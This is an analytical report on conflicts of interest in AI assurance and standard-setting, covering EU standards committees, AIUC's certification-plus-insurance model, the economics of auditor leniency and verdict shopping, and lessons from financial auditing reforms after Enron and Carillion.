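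Outsiders still cannot trace a clause to the company that proposed it. JTC 21's code of conduct forbids participants from revealing one another's identity or affiliation without consent, and its online platform lists only the national body that appointed each expert. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, investigated after a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory. In her decision of 25 November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them, but she urged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness.

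### Private standards and the case of AIUC

Private organisations can issue standards without a vote from national delegations, and they decide whom to consult. ForHumanity, a non-profit, draws on more than 1,500 contributors to write audit criteria and certification schemes, according to its *Audit Manual for Independent Audit of AI Systems v1.5* (2023). The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that evaluate the most capable models from outside, wrote AEF-1, a standard for such evaluations. It sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency. The evaluators have an interest in the access rules, which would help them do their work, but they could lose contracts under strict independence rules. AEF-1 covers how an evaluation is run and does not define how safe a model must be, so the Forum has less room to bias the verdict.

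The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, combines more roles than any other organisation described here. It launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors led by Nat Friedman, the former head of GitHub. Fortune (2025) reported that an Anthropic co-founder also invested. AIUC's standard, AIUC-1, has about 50 requirements for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks, such as answering a bank's customers, with some autonomy. Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC writes the standard, tests the agents, issues the certificates, accredits the auditors and sells the insurance that certification makes possible.

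AIUC had outside help in writing the requirements. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that they build on public frameworks, including the AI Act and the risk framework of the American standards institute NIST. Schellman, the first auditor that AIUC accredited, says that the law firm Orrick, the Cloud Security Alliance and the research organisation MITRE helped to develop them. In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Underwriting Superintelligence*, AIUC's founders, Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani, said that the companies AIUC certifies also suggest safeguards that have worked for them. Advice also comes from a deputy security chief at Anthropic and from Gray Swan and Haize Labs, which sell tests of the kind the standard requires. Security chiefs from large companies that buy AI agents contribute too. Sensiba, another auditor, now counts more than 250 security leaders in the consortium.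 The buyers' involvement is a useful check, because they would be left with the faulty product if a certificate were too lenient.

The developer pays AIUC a yearly fee, which Kvist agreed was broadly five to six figures in dollars. AIUC first compares the developer's product with the standard to identify gaps. Dattani said one customer with two or three employees needed hands-on help to put the required security measures in place and fix faults found in testing. AIUC then tests the agent, including any repairs it helped to make, and repeats the technical tests every quarter.

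A separate firm audits the documents and controls. Schellman says it has no conflicts of interest because it acts only as an assessor, never as a consultant. BSI, the UK's national standards body, now also sells this kind of audit, assessing companies against a start-up's private standard. This separation keeps the auditor out of the repair work, but Zeltser notes that the developer chooses the auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business. AIUC-1 also doesn't define "AI agent", so the developer decides which product to submit and how much of it.

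The interviewer, Nathan Labenz, who has invested in AIUC, asked how it would avoid the problem credit rating agencies had, where companies could play the agencies rating them off against one another. Kvist answered that insurance gives AIUC a financial stake in being right. AIUC planned to design and sell policies while established insurers carried the risk. Those insurers would pay AIUC according to the profit on the policies, so heavy losses would reduce or eliminate that income. Kvist added that insurers would stop working with a company that kept misjudging risk. The founders also argued that insurers do not want needlessly strict rules, because nobody would buy the cover. They cited the American insurers who, after electricity began causing house fires, funded Underwriters Laboratories, whose safety mark appears on electrical goods.

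This incentive exists for only part of what AIUC certifies. The founders treated insurance as a purchase separate from testing, and thought some low-risk products would not need it. If a certified agent is uninsured, its failures lead to no claims and AIUC loses only reputation. Even when an agent is insured, the policy gives AIUC a financial reason to prevent only the harms that lead to a payout. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026) lists financial losses from false answers, data leaks and unauthorised advice as covered. A job applicant who never finds out why an agent unfairly rejected them will not make a claim. AIUC also collects certification fees at once, while losses may take years to appear. It announced its first policy only in February 2026, so there has been little time for claims to show whether its certificates separate safe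 agents from unsafe ones.

### When there is no standard

Many AI assessments have no agreed standard, so the assessor's method becomes the criterion. At a workshop covered in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, described the usual starting point: companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". Even when a developer hires an outside evaluator, it may still shape the test. Fathomai's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* observes that the access an evaluator receives ends up determining its whole method. For example, an evaluator that can only send questions to a model cannot use methods that require inspecting the model's internal workings.

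The Frontier Model Forum, which represents the leading developers, has described how its members use outside assessors. Developers' internal teams usually assess a new model in two stages, first looking for dangerous capabilities and then checking whether the safeguards against them are adequate. They do so under safety frameworks that the developers write themselves. Outsiders may take part in either stage. Suppose an evaluator designs and runs a test, and finds that a model gives useful help on 30 per cent of a set of questions about making a pathogen. If the developer's framework sets the danger line at 50 per cent, the model passes by a standard the developer chose. The Forum's account is also guidance from the buyers of assessments on how to conduct them. It shows that developers help frame the work, but not that any of them set a threshold in order to pass.

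Some American bills would give assessors a formal role in proposing the metrics they use. Governments have also begun to offer public guidance on evaluation. Nine countries and the EU belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) is meant to build shared approaches to evaluation and describes third-party evaluators as crucial to trusted adoption. An evaluator whose client objects to a method could cite that document, but the client could still hire someone else.

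## Why might payment and rule-writing distort a verdict?

A client that can hire another assessor has power over its current one only if that assessor would lose something when the client left. DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality* and a companion paper, explained why financial auditors usually would lose something. Her reasoning also applies to AI assurance, although some of its assumptions fit this younger market less well.

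### What an assessor has to lose

An auditor's first year with a client is the most expensive, because its staff have to learn how the company works. Suppose that a first bias audit of a hiring model costs £100,000 to carry out and each later one costs £60,000. (These figures, like those in all the worked examples below, are invented.) Firms bidding for the work can foresee the savings, so the winner might charge £80,000 a year from the start. It loses £20,000 in the first year and makes £20,000 in every later one. The developer knows that if it leaves after one audit, the firm will never recover the first-year loss.

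DeAngelo argued that an auditor's other clients create an opposite pressure. If people discover that the auditor passed accounts it should have failed, those clients may leave, because a discredited auditor's report is worth little to them. Simunic and Stein (1986), in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, explain that she saw the future profit from all these clients as a "collateral bond" against cheating. Large firms have more of this profit to lose, so she expected them to be more independent than small ones.

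A simple condition combines the two pressures. Let R be the future profit from keeping the client, p the chance that outsiders expose a wrongful pass, and L the firm's loss if they do. Passing a client that should fail pays when

R > p × L

Suppose R is £2 million and L is £20 million. If p is 0.15, the expected loss is £3 million, so the firm does better by failing the system honestly. If p is 0.05, the expected loss is only £1 million, so the firm gains by passing the failing system. The firm breaks even when p is 0.10.

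These numbers would fit a firm with ten equally valuable clients, all of whom would leave after a scandal. If the firm had three such clients, L would be £6 million, and a wrongful pass would pay unless the chance of exposure was above one in three. This is a problem for anyone who assesses the most capable models, because few companies build them. For an evaluator funded by philanthropy, R can be the value of access to the developer's next model rather than a fee.

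The condition measures a temptation, which an assessor with professional pride may resist, though it can still tip a close case unconsciously.

The evidence on large financial auditors is fairly reassuring. In *Does Size Matter?*, Reynolds and Francis (2000) studied local offices of the five biggest accounting firms, because an office can depend on one client even when the whole firm does not. Each firm's largest client made up less than 0.2 per cent of the combined sales of the firm's clients, whereas the average client made up about 8 per cent of its local office's total. If dependence made offices lenient, they should have been easier on their larger clients. But among 2,439 companies in possible financial distress, offices were more likely to warn that their larger clients might not survive the coming year.

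Francis held a professorship named after KPMG, and he submitted the study to the American markets regulator while it was considering a ban on auditors selling consulting to their audit clients. The study also assumes that auditors report objectively on small clients, so it could not have detected leniency towards all clients. Even if the finding is right, it comes from firms with a very large L. Reynolds and Francis calculated that a lawsuit over a 10 per cent fall in General Motors' market value would have exceeded the yearly global revenue of any of the five firms. An AI start-up that wrongly passes a hiring model is unlikely to face anything comparable.

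### How a standard changes p and L

Whoever writes a standard can change p and L for every assessor who uses it. Suppose a standard says only that a developer must manage bias "appropriately". If the hiring model later turns out to reject qualified women, the assessor can argue that it interpreted the word reasonably. Critics will find it harder to show that the verdict was wrong, which lowers p. Other clients will forgive a defensible judgement more readily than a false one, which lowers L.

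In the example where R is £2 million, L is £20 million and p is 0.15, the expected loss from a wrongful pass is £3 million. Cutting p to 0.12 reduces it to £2.4 million, while cutting L to £15 million instead reduces it to £2.25 million. Both losses still exceed R, so a wrongful pass remains unprofitable. If the vague wording makes both cuts, the expected loss falls to £1.8 million, which is less than R, and a wrongful pass becomes profitable.

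Hackenbrack and Nelson (1996), in *Auditors' Incentives and Their Application of Financial Accounting Standards*, observed experienced auditors using vague wording in this way. The auditors had an incentive to let a client use an aggressive reporting method, but the decision depended on whether an amount could be "reasonably estimated". Some auditors received a rule under which a yes justified the aggressive method, and others a rule under which a yes justified the conservative one. The wording alone did little to restrain them. They allowed the aggressive method when the client posed a moderate risk of trouble for the auditor and insisted on the conservative one when that risk was high, and in both cases they interpreted the phrase to support their choice.

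A precise but lenient standard has a different effect, because it makes a lenient verdict correct. Suppose the standard permits a gap of 20 percentage points between the rates at which the model shortlists men and women, and the assessor measures a gap of 18. The assessor should pass the model, a second assessor would agree, and an accreditation body would find no fault with the work. Since there is no wrongful pass to expose, p is close to zero however carefully outsiders look. A rejected applicant could complain only about the standard, and the people who wrote it did not sign the certificate.

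An assessor that wants to keep a demanding client can therefore take some risk and give a more favorable verdict than the rules support, or help write a rule lenient enough for the client to pass. Writing rules takes years and also benefits the assessor's rivals, so a small firm may decide against it. A large developer that expects to undergo many assessments has more to gain from helping to write the rules.

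Assessors can also have selfish reasons to want tighter rules. Allen, Ramanna and Roychowdhury (2014), in *Auditor Lobbying on Accounting Standards*, examined how often the largest American auditors, in letters about standards proposed between 1973 and 2006, complained that a proposal would make accounts less reliable, which includes making them harder to verify. To allow for proposals that deserved the complaint, they used evaluations by two research assistants who did not know the study's purpose. Auditors were more likely to complain when lawsuits against auditors and enforcement by the regulator were more common. They found no evidence that auditors lobbied for the flexibility their clients wanted, even on standards for a single industry, where clients had more at stake. They caution that their tests cannot establish causes.

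The study is good evidence against the simplest version of the rule-writing conflict, in which assessors just repeat what their clients want. But the auditors it examined could be sued, and AI assessors with less to fear may not push for tight rules. Those that do might push for the wrong ones, because an assessor worried about blame would prefer a standard that concentrates on what is easy to verify, such as whether a developer keeps a register of risks, rather than on whether its model treats people fairly, which is hard to verify.

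### Shopping for a verdict

Assessor shopping can bias published verdicts even when every assessor is honest. Suppose three assessors work independently, and each has a 20 per cent chance of mistakenly passing a system that should fail. The chance that all three fail it is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51.2 per cent. A developer that consults all three and publishes only the best result therefore has a 48.8 per cent chance of having a pass to publish.

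The effect on customers depends on what share of systems should fail. Suppose half should, and each assessor passes a sound system 95 per cent of the time. If every developer consults one assessor, about 17 per cent of certified systems should have failed. If every developer can try up to three, the share rises to about 33 per cent, even though each assessor is as careful as before. A customer cannot tell from a certificate how many assessors the developer tried.

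*Ratings shopping and asset complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) modelled this for credit ratings, which estimate how likely a borrower is to repay. Honest agencies give a simple investment similar ratings, so the issuer, the organisation selling it, gains little by shopping for the best one. Their ratings of a complex investment differ enough to make shopping worthwhile. Skreta and Veldkamp used this to explain why ratings became inflated only in the years before the financial crisis, although issuers had been paying for them since the 1970s. An AI model that can do thousands of different tasks is closer to the complex case, especially when assessors choose their own tests.

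If all three assessors in the example used the same test and made the same mistakes, the chance of a pass would stay at 20 per cent however many the developer consulted. A detailed common standard therefore makes shopping around less useful. But if the standard is too lenient, every assessor who follows it will pass the system that should fail, and the developer won't need to shop around.

In *The Credit Ratings Game* (2010), Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro drop the assumption that agencies are honest. In their model, an agency sets its fee, privately learns whether an investment looks good or bad, and shows the issuer a proposed rating. The issuer pays only if it publishes the rating. Since no issuer will buy a bad rating, the agency earns nothing by proposing one. It inflates the rating whenever the fee exceeds the expected loss from damage to its reputation, which is the same comparison as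 R against p × L.

In the model, agencies are more likely to inflate ratings when many investors take ratings at face value, when a client is large or returns often, and during booms, when failures are rarer. A fast-growing AI market with inexperienced customers closely resembles these conditions. Paying the agency in advance, whatever its verdict, would remove its reason to inflate ratings. Issuers could still shop around for a favorable rating unless they also had to disclose every rating they requested.

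Competition can make matters worse. Two rating agencies could give investors more information than one, but they also give the issuer a second chance at a good rating. Bolton and colleagues found that, under a broad range of assumptions, the market worked less well with two agencies than with one. A monopoly can charge more for an inflated rating, but it probably also has more future business to lose. The UK government's plan to expand the assurance market could lower prices and improve methods, but it would also give developers more assessors to try.

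Bolton and colleagues describe a model by Farhi, Lerner and Tirole in which sellers may approach the strictest certifier first, because outsiders do not see a failure. An AI developer might likewise start with the strictest assessor and, if it fails, try a more lenient one.

### Who gains from the rules

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. Companies with a lot at stake spend time and money to influence rules, while each member of the public loses too little to notice much. Stigler thought companies would rather have barriers against competitors than subsidies, which newcomers could share. Among occupations licensed by American states, such as beauticians and dentists, larger ones tended to obtain licensing earlier, which he took as a sign that they used their political strength to keep others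 out.

Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that this evidence was weak. Stigler called the licensing results "not robust", and states may have licensed larger occupations first because more customers needed protection. He also assumed that a rule which helps an industry must harm the public. Within a few years the United States deregulated airlines and trucking, removing the kind of barrier he expected industries to keep. Sam Peltzman's later version, in which officials balance the demands of industry and consumers to win the most political support, is easier to defend.

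A private standards committee cannot compel anyone to follow its rules, so Stigler's theory does not apply to it directly, but the imbalance in participation may be worse. Companies can pay an employee to attend meetings for years, while the job applicants whom a hiring model rejects have no reason to know that the committee exists. When a law gives legal effect to a standard, as the EU's AI Act does, the committee gains some of a regulator's power.

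If assessors capture the rule-writing process, the rules could become too demanding. In a 1979 model of markets where buyers cannot judge quality, the economist Hayne Leland found that a profession setting its own minimum standard is likely to set it too high. Suppose 200 developers each pay £80,000 for a yearly audit, for a total of £16 million a year. Requiring quarterly audits at the same price would raise the total to £64 million. Quarterly audits might be justified, because developers change their models often, and the assessors who propose them may sincerely think so. But assessors would receive the extra £48 million, so they are poorly placed to judge whether it is well spent.

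Heavy rules also shut out competitors. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), large drug companies can bear the cost of proving that a medicine is safe and effective far better than small innovators can, and the American banking reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to leave the market. Peltzman does not conclude that such rules are bad overall. A standard that required every AI assessor to hold several accreditations could likewise improve the average audit while driving out start-ups.

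Berk and van Binsbergen (2019), in *Regulation of Charlatans in High-Skill Professions*, model a market for a scarce skill in which some professionals sell a service they do not deliver. Under assumptions they consider plausible, regulation that removes some of these charlatans leaves customers worse off, because the remaining professionals face less competition. The professionals always gain. A register of qualified AI auditors could have the same effect. However, the model measures the effect on customers, and a worthless audit of a hiring model can also harm job applicants, who did not buy the audit. This makes removing charlatans more valuable than it is in the model.

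Because developers prefer standards they already meet, they and the assessors might restrain each other. But they could also agree on a standard that suits them both, one that requires months of paid document review but sets no limit on how badly the model may behave. Such a standard would look demanding to anyone who judged it by its length, and large developers might accept the expense because it would burden their smaller rivals more.

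Self-regulation can still work in some conditions. *Quacks, Lemons, and Self Regulation* (Gehrig and Jost, 1995) describes how sellers may benefit from setting and enforcing quality standards, because bad work by one can reduce demand for all. The incentive is stronger when the group is small and its members can check one another easily. The AI Evaluator Forum may be small enough, but the UK's assurance industry, with 500 or more companies, is too large. Checking an AI audit properly can also require access to a model that the developer will not give to a rival assessor.

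### Reputation, liability and demanding buyers

Reputation protects honesty only if people eventually find out which verdicts were wrong. Bolton and colleagues assume that after an investment fails, investors can tell perfectly whether the rating agency lied, an assumption they call "somewhat extreme". A borrower's default is at least visible, but a biased hiring model can reject people for years without anyone connecting the cases, and a rare catastrophic failure may not occur during an assessor's career.

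Concern for reputation deters a firm less when exposure would come late, even if exposure is fairly likely. If a firm discounts the future at 10 per cent a year, a £20 million loss eight years away is worth about £9.3 million today. With a probability of exposure, p, of 0.15, the expected loss falls from £3 million to £1.4 million, which is less than the £2 million the firm gains by keeping the client.

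An assessor must also have profits to lose. In McLennan and Park's *The Market for Liars* (2003), the smallest bribe a reputable auditor would accept equals the chance of exposure multiplied by the value of its future fees, which are pure profit because audits in the model cost nothing to perform. Suppose an auditor earns £1 million a year and values each year's income at 90 per cent of the previous year's. Its future fees are worth £9 million, so if the chance of exposure is 20 per cent, it will refuse any bribe below £1.8 million. If competition reduces its yearly profit to £200,000, it will accept £360,000.

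McLennan and Park conclude that reputation works only while some barrier keeps new competitors from eroding the profits of reputable auditors. This would make it hard for an assurance market to be both competitive and honest. It also implies that trusted auditors charge more, but the early evidence on this was mixed. Simunic and Stein report that the eight largest accounting firms charged no more than others in a sample of 397 American audits, but significantly more among 136 Australian companies. They suspected that differences in client size and the amount of auditing work had obscured the pattern.

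A rating agency may rate accurately until investors trust it, then exploit its good reputation by collecting fees for inflated ratings, according to work by Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet that Bolton and colleagues summarise.

Repeat business encourages honesty when the returning customers are the people who rely on the verdict. An insurer that reads hundreds of certificates will learn which firms issue worthless ones. When developers pay for assurance, however, they are the returning customers, and their repeat business is the R in the condition. A new specialist, unlike a firm with many clients, often cannot afford to lose one.

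Liability requires someone who knows about the harm, can trace it to a careless assessment and has the right to sue. A vague standard makes carelessness harder to prove, and a law giving assessors immunity would remove much of the threat of being sued. An uninsured start-up with £1 million in assets cannot pay £20 million in damages, so its real L is far smaller than the harm it could cause.

Buyers can reward rigour if they can recognise it and would suffer some of the harm from a bad verdict. In McLennan and Park's model, sound companies pay more for a reputable auditor because lenders then offer them better terms. AI developers would have a similar reason to choose a strict assessor if its certificate won them customers or cheaper insurance. A bank that would lose money through an AI agent's mistakes has good reason to ask who certified it, but an employer using a biased hiring model has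 less reason, unless the applicants it wrongly rejects find out and sue.

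## What did financial auditing learn from writing its own standards?

For most of the twentieth century, American auditors were in the position that many AI assessors are in now. The companies they audited paid them, and committees of their own trade association wrote the auditing standards. In 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed, Congress gave a new board outside the profession authority over those standards and restricted what else auditors could sell to their clients, but it left companies paying their own auditors. Researchers have had more than twenty years to measure the effects.

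### How the profession ran itself

Accounting standards set out what a company must report in its published accounts, such as when it may count a sale as income, and auditing standards set out how an auditor must check those accounts. A private non-profit, the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), has written the American accounting standards since 1973. Until 2002 the accounting profession's trade association, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), wrote the auditing standards. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, left most of the standard-setting to these private bodies.

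The auditing profession could act quickly after a scandal. In 1938 the drug company McKesson & Robbins turned out to have invented about $19 million of inventory and customer debts. Its auditor, Price Waterhouse, had neither inspected the warehouses nor written to the customers to confirm the debts. Within a year the accountants' institute told its members to do both. Practitioners knew which tests were missing, which is the best argument for letting them write standards, but they had not required those tests until the fraud was exposed.

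From 1977 the AICPA also ran a system of peer review, in which one accounting firm examined another's procedures every three years. The firm under review chose and paid its reviewer. No large firm ever failed a review. A few weeks after Enron's bankruptcy, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, announced that Deloitte & Touche had given it a clean report.

The accounting profession funded the Public Oversight Board that supervised its peer reviews. In 2000 an investigation found more than 8,000 breaches of independence rules at PricewaterhouseCoopers, mostly by partners and staff with financial ties to audit clients. The SEC asked the board to examine the other large firms, but the AICPA's section for those firms refused to pay for the work.

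### Enron and Andersen

Enron filed for bankruptcy in December 2001. Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms, had audited it for about sixteen years. Andersen also sold Enron tax advice and consulting and, for part of that time, ran the internal audit work that it was supposed to examine as external auditor. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services, though Andersen's chief executive told Congress that some of the $27 million was for tax and audit-related work. Investors could see these figures only because the SEC had just begun to require companies to disclose them. That requirement was a compromise the SEC reached after several large firms lobbied against a broad ban on consulting for audit clients.

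In February 2001 Andersen's partners met to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client, and decided to keep it. One of them wrote afterwards that the fees could reach $100 million a year. The following month, after Enron complained, Andersen took Carl Bass off Enron's business. Bass, a member of the firm's internal group of technical experts, had objected to some of Enron's accounting.

This is a clear case of the payment conflict, but the sums fit DeAngelo's theory badly. Enron accounted for just over half a per cent of Andersen's worldwide revenue of about $9 billion, so the firm had far more to lose from a scandal than from losing Enron as a client. Andersen staff had shredded Enron documents, a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002, and it stopped auditing public companies that August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because of faulty jury instructions,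 but by then the firm had lost its clients. One explanation for the poor fit with the theory is that the partners who ran the Enron account had their own income and standing to protect. A firm's size offers little protection if those partners can overrule the colleagues who check their judgement.

The rule-writing conflict also contributed. Enron hid debts in separate partnerships that it left out of its own accounts. Under guidance that a FASB task force issued in 1990, a company could leave out such a partnership if, among other conditions, outside investors supplied as little as 3 per cent of its capital. Most members of the task force came from accounting firms or from companies that prepare accounts. The task force wrote the guidance for a type of lease, but accountants applied it far more widely. Under this guidance, an auditor could correctly let a company leave out a partnership with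 almost no outside money in it. One of Enron's partnerships, Chewco, did not meet even the 3 per cent minimum. Correcting this and related errors took nearly $600 million off four years of Enron's reported profits.

### What Sarbanes-Oxley changed

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, a month after another Andersen client, the telephone company WorldCom, admitted misreporting nearly $4 billion of expenses. The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to register the auditors of public companies, write auditing standards, inspect audits and punish misconduct. The PCAOB is a non-profit corporation, and the SEC approves its rules, standards and budget, according to *Financial Assurance* (2024) by the US telecommunications agency, NTIA. Exactly two of its five members must be, or have been, certified accountants. Its money comes from fees that the law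 imposes on public companies and brokers, so auditors cannot withhold funding as they did in 2000. The fees total $306 million in 2026, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB slashes 2026 budget, board member salaries in historic move*.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act bars auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit, including bookkeeping, designing financial computer systems, valuing assets and running internal audits. Tax advice remains legal if the client's audit committee approves it in advance. The partner in charge of an audit must hand over to a colleague after five years, though the firm can stay indefinitely. If someone from the audit team takes a top finance job at the client, the firm cannot audit that client for a year.

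The company still pays its auditor and can replace it, but the audit committee, made up of directors who are not executives, must now hire the auditor and set the fee. It is uncertain how much power this took from managers. In *How Do Regulatory Reforms to Enhance Auditor Independence Work in Practice?*, Fiolleau, Hoang and colleagues (2013) followed one large company's choice of a new auditor. They found that managers dominated the process and that the competing firms worked hard to please them. They studied only one company, but few outsiders have watched such a decision from inside.

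The PCAOB chose in 2003 to write its own auditing standards instead of delegating the job back to the profession. It needed standards to enforce in the meantime, so it adopted the AICPA's existing ones on an interim basis. Many were still in force twenty years later.

### Consulting, rotation and inspection

The evidence that consulting corrupts audits is weaker than the Enron case suggests. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson studied the first year of fee disclosures in *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (2002). They found that companies that paid their auditors relatively more for other services were more likely to just meet or beat analysts' forecasts. These companies also made larger accounting adjustments of the kind that managers can use to make profits look better. Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003) repeated the analysis with a measure that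 adjusted for company performance, and most of the effect disappeared. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) found that auditors with large consulting fees were no less willing to warn that a struggling client might fail.

Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004) tested the ban more directly in *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements*. A restatement is a company's correction of accounts it has already published, so it is better evidence of a bad audit than an unusual adjustment is. They found no consistent link between restatements and fees for designing financial systems or running internal audit, both of which Congress had banned. Companies that bought more tax services from their auditor restated less often, perhaps because the auditor learned something useful from the tax work, but those that bought more unspecified services restated more often.

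All four studies compare companies that chose how much consulting to buy from their auditors, so none can show what the same auditor would have done without the consulting fee. They do suggest that the type of service matters more than the total amount spent. The studies did not test another reason for the ban, which is that investors who see a large consulting bill may distrust even an honest audit.

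Replacing the whole audit firm at fixed intervals has had mixed results at best. Italy has required it since the 1970s. Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015), in *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?*, found that new Italian auditors charged 16 per cent less than normal in their first year while working 17 per cent more hours, then recovered the money through higher fees. The audited profits were less reliable in the first three years after a change. The early discount matches DeAngelo's prediction. The PCAOB considered compulsory rotation in 2011 but dropped the idea after the House of Representatives voted 321 to 62 to forbid it. The European Union adopted compulsory rotation in 2014, generally with a ten-year limit that countries may extend.

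Replacing the audit partner costs less than replacing the firm and may achieve part of the same purpose. Laurion, Lawrence and Ryans (2017), in *U.S. Audit Partner Rotations*, found no fall in the number of new errors after a new partner took over, but companies discovered and corrected more old ones. A new partner from the same firm therefore seems to help find existing errors.

The most encouraging results concern inspection. Some countries refused to let the PCAOB inspect their auditors. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared auditors the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not, using foreign companies listed in the United States. The auditors open to inspection issued more warnings about failing clients and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls, and their clients managed their profits less. DeFond and Lennox (2017) found that auditors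 became more willing to issue deserved adverse opinions after inspectors criticised their work on internal controls. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020) found that share prices reacted more strongly to profit announcements once inspections began, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more.

At least one firm was concerned enough about inspections to cheat on them. Between 2015 and 2017, KPMG staff obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect, partly through former PCAOB employees KPMG had hired. In 2019, KPMG paid $50 million to settle SEC charges, which also covered cheating on training exams.

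### Fewer deficiencies and a weaker regulator

After each inspection, the PCAOB reports how many of the audits it examined had a serious deficiency, meaning that the auditor signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. The figures below come from Thomson Reuters' *Audit deficiency rate drops in 2024 in sign of improvement* (2025) and *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025), with the latest results from Jha's *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (2026). The "Big Four" are Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC.

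| Year of inspection | Big Four | All inspected firms |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 12% | 29% |
| 2021 | 16% | 34% |
| 2022 | 26% | 40% |
| 2023 | 26% | 46% |
| 2024 | 20% | 38% |
| 2025 | 8% | 23% |

The PCAOB picks most of the audits it inspects because they look risky, as Ho and Flook (2026) note in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, so these are not failure rates for all audits. A deficient audit can also approve accurate accounts. According to *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) from the Center for Audit Quality, the industry's own association, only one of the 312 audits that inspectors reviewed in 2025 led to a restatement. Still, investors get little for their money when an auditor signs without enough evidence, even if the accounts turn out to be accurate.

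The larger problem is that the rate depends on the inspectors as well as the auditors. It rose while the PCAOB was taking a tougher line, and fell most steeply as a new administration curbed the board. George Kramer, a PCAOB lawyer for 12 years, examined the 2025 results in *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). EY's rate had dropped from 28 to 5 per cent in one year. The Big Four's combined rate had fallen from 20 to 8 per cent, when their earlier trend would have put it at 14 to 17 per cent. Kramer put the odds that chance explained the combined fall at 1 in 14,000. He also noted that the PCAOB had dated the four firms' reports across nine weeks, whereas the year before it had dated all four on the same day. He suspects that some firms persuaded the board or the SEC to remove findings.

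Kramer admits that this is speculation, since the law keeps the process secret. EY told Ho and Flook that the result came from a $1 billion investment in staff and technology. The PCAOB's acting chair had also reported better preliminary results in 2025, before the new board members arrived, which suggests that they did not create the whole improvement. But regulators elsewhere have not seen the same progress. The international forum of audit regulators reports that the share of inspected audits with findings has risen since 2022 (Accounting Today, *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*). It is unclear from the American figures how much of the fall came from better audits.

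The political pressure on the PCAOB is easier to document. In 2025 the House passed a measure to abolish the board, but the Senate removed it. The SEC replaced all but one of the board's members and appointed Demetrios Logothetis as chair. JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB* describes him as a retired EY auditor. The SEC also cut the board's 2026 budget by 9.4 per cent to $362 million and the chair's pay by 52 per cent, CFO Dive reported. The board has since approved a budget of $350 million for 2027, subject to the SEC's agreement (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). Disciplinary actions fell from 51 to 37 in 2025, and total penalties halved to about $17.6 million (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader*), less than Andersen billed Enron for non-audit work in 2000.

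The board is also changing what it inspects. In CFO Brew's *PCAOB chair charts new course for audit inspections*, Logothetis argues that inspectors can't learn much about a whole firm from a small, non-statistical sample of its audits, and proposes to concentrate on each firm's system of quality control. His criticism of the sample is fair, but a firm can have excellent procedures on paper, as Andersen's clean peer review showed. Inspectors find out whether anyone followed those procedures by reopening individual audits. Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* reports that the PCAOB has also proposed to drop a requirement that the largest auditors bring in an outside expert to evaluate their quality control systems. Cohn (2026) reported in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* that the board planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate.

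Sarbanes-Oxley kept the PCAOB from depending on auditors for money but left it exposed to influence from the SEC and, through the SEC, from the president. In CFO Brew's *PCAOB chair Jim Logothetis addresses the board's credibility problem*, Logothetis recalls a representative of one large firm letting slip a remark about how to "manage the PCAOB".

### Britain after Carillion

The British construction company Carillion collapsed in January 2018 with nearly £7 billion in liabilities and £29 million in cash. KPMG had audited it for 19 years, earned £29 million from it and never qualified its opinion. The regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), fined KPMG £21 million in 2023. A tribunal had fined it £14.4 million in 2022 because its staff gave FRC inspectors false information about the Carillion audit and one other.

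Sir John Kingman, who reviewed the Financial Reporting Council (FRC) for the government in 2018, called it "a rather ramshackle house". The FRC relied partly on voluntary payments from the industry and lacked a proper basis in law. Kingman recommended replacing it with a new Audit, Reporting and Governance Authority, with powers and funding set by statute. In a 2019 study of the audit market, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that audit committees only partly solved the conflict created by companies paying their own auditors, because companies often chose auditors for "cultural fit" or "chemistry" rather than tough scrutiny. The CMA wanted most large companies to appoint two auditors jointly, at least one from outside the Big Four, and the Big Four to manage their audit and consulting arms separately.

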